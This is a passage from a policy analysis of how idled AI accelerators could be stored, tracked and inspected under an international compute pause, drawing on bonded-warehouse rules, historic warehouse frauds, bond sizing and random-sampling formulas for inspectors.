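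If the bay handled two racks a day, testing all 1,389 racks from a site with 100,000 accelerators would take nearly two years. Testing a random sample of 100 racks would take 50 days, so sampling is the realistic choice. The bay would also let the depot's staff run 72 accelerators at a time, so inspectors would have to seal its power supply between tests.

### Drives with model weights and customer data

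The drives beside the accelerators keep their contents when the power goes off, unlike the accelerators' own memory. Each compute tray in Lenovo's rack has room for eight 3.84-terabyte data drives and a smaller drive for the operating system. A fully equipped rack would hold 162 drives, and 1,389 such racks would hold about 225,000.

These drives may hold customers' files, saved stages of a training run, or a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, so a single drive could hold three copies. Losing that drive could harm its owner more than losing the four accelerators in the same tray.

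Owners could erase the drives before the move. If a drive is encrypted, the US standards agency NIST accepts destroying the key and leaving the scrambled data in place, which is quick. HPE includes self-encrypting drives in its parts list for these racks. But a rival government may want to preserve evidence of what the racks did before the stop order, and erasure would destroy it. A court may also have ordered an owner to keep some of the data.

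Sending the drives to the depot inside the racks avoids that conflict but gives the depot's staff, and perhaps its host government, a very long time to attack the encryption or look for the keys. The data may also fade. The industry's endurance standard requires a worn data-center drive to retain its contents for only three months without power at 40°C. Drives retain data much longer if they are lightly used or stored at lower temperatures, but after five years without power a drive is not reliable enough to hold the only copy of anything.

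For most owners, the best arrangement is to remove the drives, copy any data they must retain, and keep the originals in a safe that both they and the inspectors have sealed. The accelerators can use new drives when the pause ends. Removing 225,000 drives is tedious, though, and the handover list has to show which slots are supposed to be empty.

### Twitter's hurried move from Sacramento

Owners in a hurry have skipped most of these steps before. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Twitter cleared part of its Sacramento data center in December 2022. The site held about 5,200 racks, each weighing about 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes). Twitter's managers expected the move to Portland, Oregon, to take six to nine months. Musk, who had bought the company in October, went to the site shortly before Christmas, opened a floor panel with a pocketknife and unplugged a rack.

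His team bought bolt cutters and headlamps, hired a cheap local moving company and rolled the racks onto trucks. They moved more than 700 racks in three days, when the previous record at that building was 30 in a month.

Some of the servers held user data that Twitter was supposed to erase before moving them. Musk's cousin James, who helped run the move, learned this after the team had unplugged the servers. The team put padlocks on the trucks, sent the combinations to Portland in a spreadsheet, and used Apple AirTags to track the load. By James Musk's account, everything arrived safely.

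The episode shows that labor and trucks are not the main limit on speed. Moving 1,389 racks out of a building would take six days at the pace Musk's team set and almost four years at the earlier record pace. But Twitter's servers had no liquid cooling to drain, and nobody outside the company needed proof that all of them had arrived. A padlock can't provide that proof if several people know its combination, because it doesn't show who opened the truck.

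A supervised move would fall between these two speeds. If one crew could drain, pack and load four racks a day, ten crews would clear the site in 35 working days. Even with the 14 days' notice Scher and colleagues require for a transfer, that would fit within the 120 days they allow for consolidating chips. But inspectors would have to watch ten crews at once.

Twitter also had outages for about two months afterwards. In March 2023 Musk called the closure a mistake, because he had not known that the company's software contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. An owner under a stop order wants the accelerators idle anyway, but the same halls may contain storage or login systems that hospitals or banks depend on, and someone has to find these systems before the movers arrive.

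### How much there would be to move

A government agreement covering every frontier AI chip in the world would apply to 20.2 million chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. If all of them sat in 72-accelerator racks of 1.36 tonnes each, they would fill about 280,000 racks weighing 380,000 tonnes in total.

The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about 25% of the world total and China's share at just over 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of their 20.2 million, or 5.5%, to China, so they are evidently using the same total. The 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to known owners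 must be H100-equivalents as well.

Limits on training depend on H100-equivalents, but a depot's keeper has to find room for physical chips, and the two counts can differ greatly. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 provide as much computing power as 2 million H100s. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, by contrast, had more chips than H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents came from Trainium2 chips with about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so the campus must have held around 740,000 of them.

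The two totals are close because fast Nvidia chips and slow older ones roughly cancel out. The sales in Epoch AI's table add up to about 20.7 million physical chips by the end of 2025, with data for the last quarter incomplete. Only about 2.5 million of these were B200s or B300s, the types that go into 72-accelerator racks, and some of those went into smaller servers instead. Nvidia has since begun to ship a newer generation, Rubin, though Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

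Most of the chips would therefore come out of lighter, less crowded racks. Nvidia's own eight-accelerator H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. A cabinet with four of these servers, plus power supplies and switches, might weigh 750 kilograms and hold 32 accelerators. The estimates below treat all older chips as if they were in such racks, which is crude because Google and Amazon use their own designs. They also assume that a truck carries ten crated racks of the heavy type or 20 of the light type, and that crates are not stacked and each takes up four square meters of floor, including its share of the aisles.

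| What moves | Racks | Weight without crates | Truckloads | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100,000 accelerators in 72-chip racks | 1,389 | 1,900 tonnes | 139 | 5,600 m² |
| 20.2 million chips, all in 72-chip racks | 280,000 | 380,000 tonnes | 28,000 | 1.1 km² |
| 20.2 million H100-equivalents, all as B200s or B300s | 111,000 | 151,000 tonnes | 11,000 | 0.4 km² |
| 20.7 million chips, 2.5 million in 72-chip racks and the rest 32 to a rack | 600,000 | 470,000 tonnes | 32,000 | 2.4 km² |

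The last row is the most realistic. Its racks would fit in 24 warehouses of 100,000 square meters each, and 32,000 truckloads is a small amount of freight for the world's road haulers. The difficult part is preparing 600,000 racks under supervision. At four racks per crew per day, that would take 150,000 crew-days, or 100 days for 1,500 crews.

Moving only the trays, instead of whole racks, would save space. If a packed tray weighs 40 kilograms and 16 fit on a pallet, the 25,000 trays from one site would fill about 1,560 pallets and 60 trucks. Stacked four high on warehouse shelving, the pallets might need 1,200 square meters of floor, about a fifth of what the racks would take up.

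These totals are out of date. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is faster. Epoch AI's sales table implies that the physical stock increased about 1.8-fold in 2025, while computing power tripled. If the stock grew at a similar rate in 2026, planners would need nearly twice the space given in the last row.

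### Accelerators already in storage

Warehouses already hold many AI chips, because companies often receive them before they have somewhere to run them. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter after the sale, and 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts many chips as sold when they reach the company that assembles the servers, so delivery can add a further delay. It excludes unsold stock held by Nvidia and other manufacturers.

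That leaves 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents in warehouses, server factories and half-finished data halls. At the price of a B300, about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, they would be worth $68 billion to $136 billion. The true value was probably lower, because Google's chips cost much less for the same computing power. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances, puts the value of GPUs in warehouses at more than $200 billion. His figure is not impossible, since sales have risen since the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's numbers better support the lower range.

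Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem. He explained that Microsoft had enough chips but not enough finished buildings with power, which left chips idle. A stop order would deliberately create the same shortage of usable data centers.

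Export rules have also left chips unsold. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy. A few months later it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. The chips were evidently still usable after some months in storage, but this is only weak evidence about how they would fare over five years.

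Chinese customs officers have also held up imports. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of officers to major ports to look for Nvidia chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs authorities had told agents that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted to enter the country. An import ban leaves the goods with the shipper or a freight company, which can often send them somewhere else. A depot's keeper would have to refuse requests to send the chips elsewhere throughout the pause. Customs law has more developed arrangements for this, including bonds.

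All these stores keep ordinary commercial records. Their owners and insurers want to know where the chips are, but the owners do not have to convince a hostile government.

### Running the depot

The depot's climate is easy to control, since an ordinary warehouse with heating and dehumidifiers is enough. The reseller Wiredzone lists storage limits of −40 to 60°C and 5% to 95% relative humidity, without condensation, for a Supermicro GPU server. Lenovo gives a humidity range of 20% to 80% for its rack, but only for operation. A depot kept at about 20°C and 45% humidity would be within both sets of limits.

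Condensation is more likely to cause damage. If a crate comes off a truck at −10°C and someone opens it in a warm hall, water will form on the circuit boards, so staff should leave the crate closed until its contents have warmed up. Lenovo also warns that dust and reactive gases can harm its rack, especially in humid air, so an old chemical store or a shed by the sea would need good air filters.

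A rack stored within these limits may still fail to start after several years. Rubber seals in the coolant connections can dry out, and small batteries on the circuit boards run down. A keeper could power up a few racks in the test bay each year to find such problems while there is still time to order spare parts.

Fire is a greater danger in a depot than in a powered-down data hall, because wooden crates, cardboard and foam burn well. A single fire could also destroy the accelerators from several sites. Fire-resistant walls can divide the stock into compartments, and metal crates would remove much of the fuel. Sprinklers are still necessary, but keeping their pipes empty until a smoke detector responds would reduce the risk of soaking the stock by accident. Any backup batteries should go to a separate building.

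Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. A depot with a gate, a loading dock, a patrol and a control room would need around 20 guards. The Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry body, publishes security standards for warehouses that store valuable goods, and electronics companies already require their contractors to meet them. Those standards are aimed at thieves, so a custodian would add rules against dishonest staff, such as never letting anyone enter the storage area alone, and would have the guards report to someone other than the keeper.

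Insurance may be harder to obtain than guards. At $43,000 each, 100,000 B300s are worth $4.3 billion, and one truck with ten racks carries accelerators worth $31 million. Few insurers would cover a $4.3 billion stock in a single building alone, so the keeper would need a group of insurers or several depots. Policies also commonly exclude seizure by a government and shortages found only during a stock count, two of the losses a custodian has most reason to fear.

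Governments could cover the difference themselves. A US federal program already does something similar for museums by promising to pay for loss or damage to artworks on loan, so museums don't need to buy commercial insurance for them. For accelerators, the parties would have to agree on a value that falls over time, since a chip that cost $43,000 when it went into storage may be worth far less when it comes out.

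Finally, the keeper has to store the stock in separate groups. Crates that inspectors have not yet counted need their own locked area, as do damaged ones and any whose papers do not match. Counted crates should stay grouped by owner, so that the bankruptcy of one company does not tie up another's property in court. If a seal from one site turned out to be faulty, grouping crates by site of origin as well would let inspectors recount that site's racks without opening the rest. The keeper would lose some floor space to half-empty bays and could not follow the usual warehouse practice of putting each new delivery wherever there is room.

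## What bonded and field warehouses show about custody

Importers and customs authorities have long used bonded warehouses, which resemble depots for idled AI accelerators. In a bonded warehouse, a private keeper holds imported goods on which nobody has yet paid duty. The goods may not leave without permission from customs, and the keeper promises in advance to pay if they do. These warehouses are useful evidence on whether goods have to leave their owner's premises to be held securely, and on how far a financial penalty can replace an inspector.

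### From arrival to withdrawal

The United States has detailed rules for bonded warehouses in Part 19 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Customs Warehouses, Container Stations and Control of Merchandise Therein*. Anyone who wants to open one applies to the port director, the senior customs official at the nearest port. The application includes a plan of the building, evidence that it is or can be insured against fire, and a certificate that the stock records meet the rules. The port director may look into the applicant's character and finances and ask for every employee's fingerprints. The building must be impossible to break into without leaving obvious damage.

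The keeper then takes out a bond with a surety, usually an insurance company, which agrees to pay if the keeper does not. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic custodial bond conditions*, if a default involves goods, the keeper and the surety are jointly liable for the goods' full value. For alcohol and restricted or prohibited goods, they owe three times the value.

When a shipment arrives, the importer declares it for storage and pays no duty yet. The warehouse keeper and the carrier compare the load with the papers and have 15 days to sign a joint report of any discrepancy. If they report nothing, the keeper is responsible for the quantity the papers show. This rule is much stricter than the one for an ordinary freight receipt.

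The warehouse keeper normally marks each shipment with its customs entry number and records its location, quantity, and every addition and withdrawal. The keeper must count the whole stock at least once a year and tell customs the date beforehand so that officers can attend. If goods worth 1% or more of a shipment are missing, or the duty on them exceeds $100, the keeper must alert the port director immediately and confirm the loss in writing within five business days. The duty, with interest, is due within 20 days of the end of that month.

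Goods leave under a permit. If they are moving to another place with the duty still unpaid, the keeper remains responsible until the next carrier signs for them. The keeper must retain the records for five years after the last of the shipment leaves.

Section 1557 of the customs title of the U.S. Code allows goods to stay in a bonded warehouse for five years from importation, or longer if customs agrees. Under section 1559, goods that stay beyond the limit count as abandoned to the government. Five years is about the longest that custody of idled accelerators might have to last, but if the pause ran past the limit, the abandonment rule would give the accelerators to the host government. An agreement on AI chips would instead need a rule that storage continues until the parties agree to end it.

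### The owner's building as a bonded warehouse

US customs rules recognize ten classes of warehouse. In class 1, the government stores goods it is examining or has seized, on premises it owns or leases. Class 3 is a public warehouse, where the keeper stores imports for other companies. Class 2 is an importer's private warehouse and holds only goods that belong or are consigned to its keeper. An importer can therefore keep custody of its own goods in a building it already owns or rents. If it also keeps ordinary stock there, the port director may accept a wall, a fence or even a painted line to separate that stock from the bonded goods.

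Whether to demand a bond is therefore a separate decision from whether to move the accelerators. A government could treat a shut data hall as a kind of class 2 warehouse, leaving the racks in place while the operator posted a bond, kept the register and paid for any missing accelerators. A government could also run a depot itself without a bond.

A private warehouse has one serious weakness, which is that the same company owns and keeps the goods, so only customs has a reason to complain if some go missing. In a public warehouse, an importer that gets back 71 crates out of 72 will complain too, because the missing crate was its property. The weakness is tolerable for furniture, since an importer that cheats saves only the duty. But an owner that secretly removes accelerators from storage gains whatever they can earn while its competitors' chips are off. A bonded data hall would therefore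 need closer inspection than a depot whose keeper has no use for the chips.

### From resident officers to spot audits

Customs once relied much less on the proprietor. The U.S. Code's *Bonded Warehouses* still puts a customs officer in charge of each warehouse, with joint custody of the goods alongside the proprietor. Under the older practice, each of them had a lock on the door, so neither could enter alone. The government supervised distilleries similarly. An 1866 law put government officers on the premises to stop rampant tax evasion, and bonded warehouses for spirits had to be under government lock.

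GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed that system in *Alcohol and Tobacco Excise Taxes* (1977), after monitoring inspections at 13 facilities. It concluded that resident officers were no longer necessary and that the government could protect its revenue better with fewer people. The officers had watched production closely but had not examined the companies' financial records, which might have revealed unpaid tax. According to notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs law, Congress made on-site supervision and government locks optional in 1979.

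The Customs Service withdrew its officers from bonded warehouses on December 1, 1982. A circular from ATF, the bureau that then taxed alcohol, told proprietors to cross out "Customs Officer" on the old forms and write "Proprietor". Customs could now supervise by auditing records and doing occasional counts and spot checks.

Pressure for faster trade carried the change further. In the early 1990s, the Senate Finance Committee described customs legislation as an exchange in which importers would get their goods through more easily but face penalties if they failed to keep records that customs could audit. A few years later, one commenter on a proposed rule objected to keeping aisles open between bonded goods because space was valuable. Customs agreed to drop the requirement and to give keepers "a reasonable time" to produce goods for a check (Federal Register, 1997). This is sensible for goods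 such as shoes, but it might give a keeper of accelerators enough time to bring them back from another building before the check.

Resident officers had let the government know about each movement as it happened, but with audits it might learn of one months later, if it had auditors to send. In 1991, GAO found that ATF's 40 or so field auditors, whom the bureau had hired for tax work, were spending almost all their time on arson cases. The inspectors who checked tax compliance in their place did not need any college training in accounting. Bonds were also neglected. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Electronic Bond Transmission* (2026), a proposed rule, cites a 2011 audit of bonds for single shipments, which found incomplete and wrongly valued bonds and cargo that customs had released before a bond was in place.

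Britain made a similar change and suffered heavy losses. Its excise warehouses hold alcohol and tobacco on which tax is still owed. Until 1993, customs officers visited them regularly and could examine every consignment bound for export. When the European single market opened that January, Customs ended the regular visits and relied instead on a form that traveled with each load and came back stamped by the receiving warehouse. The National Audit Office's *Losses to the Revenue from Frauds on Alcohol Duty* (2001) found that in most of the frauds that followed, criminals had forged the stamp and sold the alcohol in Britain. Even a genuine form could take six months to return, so by the time an auditor looked, the people responsible for the load had usually disappeared.

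Known losses rose from £0.2 million in 1993–94 to £339 million in 1997–98, and by 2000 they had reached £884 million. About £350 million of that came from a single warehouse. Keepers, haulers or owners had to give a financial guarantee, but it covered the duty on only one consignment, however many they sent. A trailer of spirits carried about £100,000 in duty on average, so £350 million was the duty on about 3,500 trailers. Courts later confiscated a little over £23 million from the fraudsters.

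The losses fell to £12.6 million in 1998–99. By then, Customs had teams intercepting suspicious loads, and any officer could immediately delay a removal. It is unclear which of these measures helped more, but the guarantees probably helped little, since Customs had weakened them in 1995 by dropping the guarantee for goods in storage.

### Field warehousing and the salad-oil fraud

Field warehousing puts an independent custodian on the owner's premises. It developed to help companies borrow against stock they could not easily move, such as oil in a refinery's tanks. A warehouse company leases the part of the borrower's site where the stock is, locks or fences it, and puts its own custodian in charge. It then issues receipts for the goods, which the borrower gives to a lender as security. The custodian may release goods only with the lender's consent. This is the closest commercial equivalent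 to sealing accelerators in place under an outside custodian.

However, the keeper can have little independence from the borrower. The borrower pays for the service, and the custodian is often a former employee of the borrower who knows the site and the staff. In the late 1950s, a field-warehousing subsidiary of American Express had about 500 client accounts, but all its profits came from two companies with the same owner, Tino DeAngelis. Foerster (2024) describes how DeAngelis used one of them, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining, to deceive the subsidiary.

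In June 1960, an anonymous caller told the subsidiary's chief executive that Allied's tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, contained water. The caller said that a metal chamber filled with soybean oil sat under the hatch through which inspectors measured the contents. The chief executive ordered a surprise inspection. Inspectors found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatches, and water in all five tanks they checked before stopping for the weekend. When they returned, the other tanks looked normal. A report later attributed the water to broken steam pipes, and the subsidiary kept vouching for Allied's oil for three more years.

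Pipes connected the more than 70 tanks, according to Novel Investor's *Lessons from the Salad Oil Swindle*. While inspectors were at one tank, DeAngelis's staff could pump oil between two others. Most of the tanks held salt water under a thin layer of oil.

Allied went bankrupt in November 1963 after betting heavily on oil prices. By then the subsidiary had issued receipts for twice as much vegetable oil as there was in the whole United States. About 1.85 billion pounds (840,000 tonnes) was missing. When somebody opened the tap on a tank that should have held $4 million worth of soybean oil, seawater ran out for 12 days. Claims against the subsidiary exceeded $150 million, almost the entire stock-market value of American Express. American Express settled for $60 million in 1967.

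The inspectors had measured the oil only where DeAngelis let them. They had not shut the pipes and checked all the tanks at once, even after finding water in five of them. Apparently nobody compared the receipts with the national supply of oil either, which would have exposed the fraud without a visit to Bayonne.

### Duplicate receipts at Qingdao

Storing goods away from the owner's site prevents some of these tricks but did not protect the banks that lent to Dezheng Resources, a Chinese aluminum company. Dezheng stored metals and alumina, the raw material for aluminum, at the ports of Qingdao and Penglai. Caixin Global's *Dezheng Founder Gets 23 Years in Prison Over Port Forgery Scandal* (2018) reports that between 2012 and 2014 the company forged and duplicated receipts for this stock and borrowed against them. The investigation at Qingdao focused on bonded warehouses at the Dagang terminal,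 according to Metal Bulletin's *The biggest warehouse frauds of recent times*.

The port held plenty of real material. The trade publication AJOT reports that, by the port operator's count, the case involved up to 80,000 tonnes of aluminum, 20,000 tonnes of copper and about 300,000 tonnes of alumina. A banker who visited could have seen a real stack of ingots without learning that another bank held a receipt for it. The lenders had no common register of earlier claims, and they evidently did not confirm with one another that each cargo was pledged only once.

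According to court figures reported by Zawya, Dezheng raised 12.3 billion yuan on fake receipts and certificates, and another 3.6 billion yuan from 13 banks by pledging the same cargoes repeatedly. Together that is about $2.3 billion at the exchange rate in Caixin Global's report. The losses were probably smaller than the sums raised. *Potential losses in suspected China port metals financing fraud top $1.2b* (Burton and Wong, 2014) gave an early estimate. The court sentenced Dezheng's founder, Chen Jihong, to 23 years in prison and fined the company 3.012 billion yuan.

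Storing metal away from its owner may not have made the keeper independent of that owner. Lincoln Daily News reported that investigators were looking into whether Dezheng's subsidiary Decheng Mining had obtained multiple receipts because an affiliate managed logistics in the Dagang bonded zone. Traders also said that at least two trading houses had moved metal out as soon as they heard about the scandal. If a depot's records came into doubt, chip owners might likewise rush to remove their chips, just when inspectors most needed the chips to stay in place.

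### Applying the lessons to accelerators

Accelerators are easier to track than vegetable oil because each has its own serial number and electronic identity. A single register of these, open to every inspectorate and lender with an interest in the chips, would expose the trick used at Qingdao. It would show a conflict if the same accelerator appeared in two depots or if two companies declared it as part of their stock.

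The problem of the measuring hatch is harder to avoid. If inspectors identify the 72 accelerators in a rack only through the operator's management software, the operator controls what they see, and the responses could come from chips in another hall. Inspectors should therefore bring their own test equipment, choose which trays to open, and seal the neighboring halls before they start. They should also compare the total with chipmakers' sales records, since a company that bought 120,000 accelerators and declared 100,000 would need to account for the other 20,000.

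A custodian's income should not depend on the owner it watches. American Express's subsidiary had a strong reason to accept the explanation that steam pipes had broken, because Allied was one of the two clients that kept it profitable. Governments could collect a fee on every idled accelerator and pay all custodians from a common fund, so that no owner could reward a custodian for overlooking a loss.

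### How large the bond would have to be

Customs bonds are often small. The U.S. Customs Service's *Monetary Guidelines for Setting Bond Amounts* (1991) set a minimum of $25,000 per warehouse building, though a port director may demand more. NASBP, a trade association for the surety business, lists the same minimum in a 2024 guide. A closer precedent for accelerators is the bond on a single shipment that could threaten public health or safety if the importer failed to return it on demand. The 1991 guidelines set that bond at three times the shipment's declared value or more. For 100,000 Nvidia B300s at $43,000 each, the bond would be at least $12.9 billion.

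Whether that is enough depends on what the owner could gain. Suppose that the owner gains *G* from diverting one accelerator, that inspectors catch the diversion with probability *q*, and that the owner then forfeits *B* but keeps the gain. If the owner cares only about the average result, cheating does not pay as long as

*q* × *B* > *G*, or *B* > *G* / *q*

For someone who steals an accelerator to sell it, *G* is at most about its price. A bond of three times the price therefore deters the theft if the chance of being caught is greater than one in three.

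An owner who wants to use the accelerator may gain much more. Chips still running during a pause could earn unusually high rents because computing power would be scarce. If an accelerator earned $20 an hour after costs, an assumed figure, it would bring in $14,600 in a month and about $175,000 in a year, or four times its price.

| What happens to one accelerator | Gain | Bond needed if the chance of detection is 90% | 50% | 10% |
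|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at the price of a new one | $43,000 | $48,000 | $86,000 | $430,000 |
| Used for a month | $14,600 | $16,000 | $29,000 | $146,000 |
| Used for a year | $175,000 | $195,000 | $350,000 | $1.75 million |

A bond of three times the price would be $129,000 per accelerator, which would not deter a year's use even if detection were certain. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond for 100,000 accelerators would have to be $35 billion, about eight times what the chips cost.

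A much smaller bond could work if the owner forfeited all of it for any concealed diversion, instead of a fixed sum per missing chip. Nobody could run 100,000 accelerators in secret for a year. If inspectors were certain to notice within a month, the owner would gain at most $1.46 billion, so a $1.5 billion bond would be just enough. The same bond would easily deter the secret use of 1,000 accelerators for a year, which would earn $175 million. Secretly using 10,000 would earn $146 million a month, so the bond would be enough only if inspectors had at least an even chance of catching the diversion within about five months.

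Forfeiting the whole bond would be a harsh penalty for a miscount, so owners should pay a fixed sum per chip for losses they report promptly and forfeit the bond only for losses they conceal. After the first concealed theft, an owner would face no further penalty for later ones unless the law added prison sentences or confiscation of the remaining chips.

These calculations fail for an owner who wants to win a race. If a company expected a forbidden training run to give it a lead worth $100 billion, and the chance of detection were 50%, the bond would have to be $200 billion to offset the gain. No surety would write one that large, and few companies could deposit the cash. A company that expects to win might also treat the bond as a cost of the project.

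A surety with $1.5 billion at stake would at least have a strong reason to send its own inspectors, but others might then rely on it and stop checking. Foerster quotes one of DeAngelis's lenders, who later explained, "We dealt with American Express."

### When the government breaks the rules

A customs bond protects the government from the keeper. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) describes it as a contract between the principal (here, the keeper) and the surety, "with CBP as the beneficiary". The keeper and the surety also agree to protect the United States from any loss arising from the keeper's operation. The government does not promise in return to leave the goods alone. If it took accelerators out of a bonded data hall, only the government would have the right to claim on the bond.

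The parties could instead name a rival government as the beneficiary, so that China would receive the money if accelerators left an American depot. But if the host government seized the accelerators, the keeper and the surety would be penalized for something neither could prevent. Commercial sureties would probably exclude seizure by a state, as insurers commonly do, and the host government could forbid a surety under its jurisdiction to pay.

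A warehouse receipt also gives its holder no power over the local authorities. Business Recorder's *Qingdao scandal casts a long shadow over metal markets* describes how Chinese investigators sealed off parts of the two ports and seized metal that Decheng Mining had pledged to companies such as the trading house Mercuria. The investigators were pursuing a fraud, but a government that wanted the goods for itself could have sealed off the ports just as easily.

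A government could post its own bond by depositing money in a neutral country. To deter breakout, the government would have to value the deposit more than the accelerators, perhaps even during a military crisis. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, about 70 times the price of 100,000 B300s, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. A smaller deposit might still discourage minor violations if both sides trusted the bank to release the money only under the agreed conditions.

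## How many inspectors each arrangement needs

A bond deters cheating only if inspectors are likely to catch it, and that depends on how often they visit and how many racks they check. Before governments can work out how many inspectors to hire, they have to agree on a detection goal, which sets the smallest diversion inspectors must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how quickly they must do so.

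### Setting the detection goal

The IAEA's inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" rather than trying to account for every gram of uranium and plutonium. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A timeliness goal limits how long inspectors may take to notice that such an amount is gone. The limit is longer for material that needs more processing before a state could use it in a weapon.

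The IAEA's timeliness goal for checking highly enriched uranium is one month. The agency reminded Iran of this in a July 2025 letter and said that the check on Iran's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). The goal gave other governments a date from which they had reason to worry, though it could not get inspectors into the buildings.

For accelerators, the equivalent of a significant quantity is enough computing power to complete a forbidden training run in a given time. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report to the government. At half its peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues also assume, one H100 performs

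1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day

The run would therefore take about 1.17 million H100-days, and a cheat who wanted to finish in 90 days would need 13,000 H100-equivalents. If each accelerator in a recent rack is as fast as 2.5 H100s, a rack of 72 provides 180 H100-equivalents, and the cheat would need some 72 racks. (That this is also the number of accelerators in a rack is a coincidence.)

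Inspectors guarding against such a run could reasonably aim for a 90% chance of noticing the loss of 72 racks within a month. Even if the racks started work on the day they disappeared, other governments would then have about two months to respond before the training run finished.

The choice of 10^26 is open to dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that set a firm limit on the size of a training run: 10^24 operations in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the remaining two. A cheat would need about 722 racks for 90 days to finish a run of 10^27 operations, while a single rack could finish one of 10^24 in about 65 days.

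A goal that is adequate at the start of a pause may also become too lax. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, so a limit has to fall over time to keep covering it. If the computing power needed halved every year, a goal of 72 racks would have to shrink to nine after three years. A pause that also slowed research on algorithms would give inspectors more time, but a cheat could still use publications and existing code.

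### How many racks to check

Inspectors can have a good chance of noticing a large loss without checking every rack. Suppose a site has *N* racks on its register, *d* of them are missing or empty, and inspectors choose *n* at random. The chance that a given bad rack escapes the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, the chance that a second one also escapes is 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), because the *n* chosen racks must all be among the other *N* − 1. The terms continue to 1 − *n*/(*N* − *d* + 1), and the product of all *d* terms is the chance that the inspectors miss the loss altogether.

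The denominators differ little, so their average, *N* − (*d* − 1)/2, can replace each of them. If *β* is the chance of a miss that the parties will accept, then

*β* ≈ (1 − *n* / (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2))^*d*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2)

For the site with 100,000 accelerators, *N* is 1,389. With *β* = 0.1, the sample depends on the goal as follows.

| Size of forbidden run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days | Racks needed | Racks to check at the site |
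|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 722 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 72 | 43 |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 7 | 389 |
| 10^24 | 130 | 1 | 1,250 |

Inspectors looking for 72 missing racks need to check only 3% of the site. If a single missing rack matters, they have to check 90% of it, which is 29 times as much work. Choosing between sealing and depots changes the number of racks to check far less, because the formula for that number doesn't include the building the racks are in.

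The sample works only if inspectors draw it themselves from a complete register and the operator finds out which racks were drawn too late to move anything. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends short-notice visits at random times for this reason. His sampling formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same item twice. For 72 missing racks, it gives almost the same sample size, 43. But for one missing rack it gives about 3,200, more than twice the number of racks at the site, so it is unsuitable for a strict goal.

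A cheat gains little by taking racks from several sites instead of one, provided inspectors visit every site and compare results. If someone took seven racks from each of ten sites and inspectors checked 43 racks at each, they would have an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong at a given site. Their chance of finding nothing wrong across all ten would be only 11%, close to the 10% that the goal allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together, so applying the goal to each site separately would not be enough.

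Taking single trays instead of whole racks would make cheating easier to find, if the check is good enough. Seventy-two racks hold 1,296 trays, and a cheat who took that many, one per rack, would leave only 93 racks at the site untouched. Two racks chosen at random would almost certainly include one with a tray missing. But a dummy tray with a copied serial number would pass a quick check, so inspectors need a large sample for checking seals and serial numbers and a small one for slow checks of what is inside.

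### Shavit's scheme for chips in use

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the best-known proposal for inspecting AI chips by random sample, deals with chips that are running. Each chip's built-in software would save a record of the model weights held in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering, and ask the owner to show which training run each record came from.

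The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*m))) × *T*m / *T*

Here *p* is the required chance of detection, *H* is the size of the forbidden run, *a* is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips. The fraction *H*/*aTC* is the share of all chips that the run must use. The last bracket is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one record, where *f* is the number of records per day and *T*m is the length of the monitoring period. With a period of 30 days, that chance is 95%.

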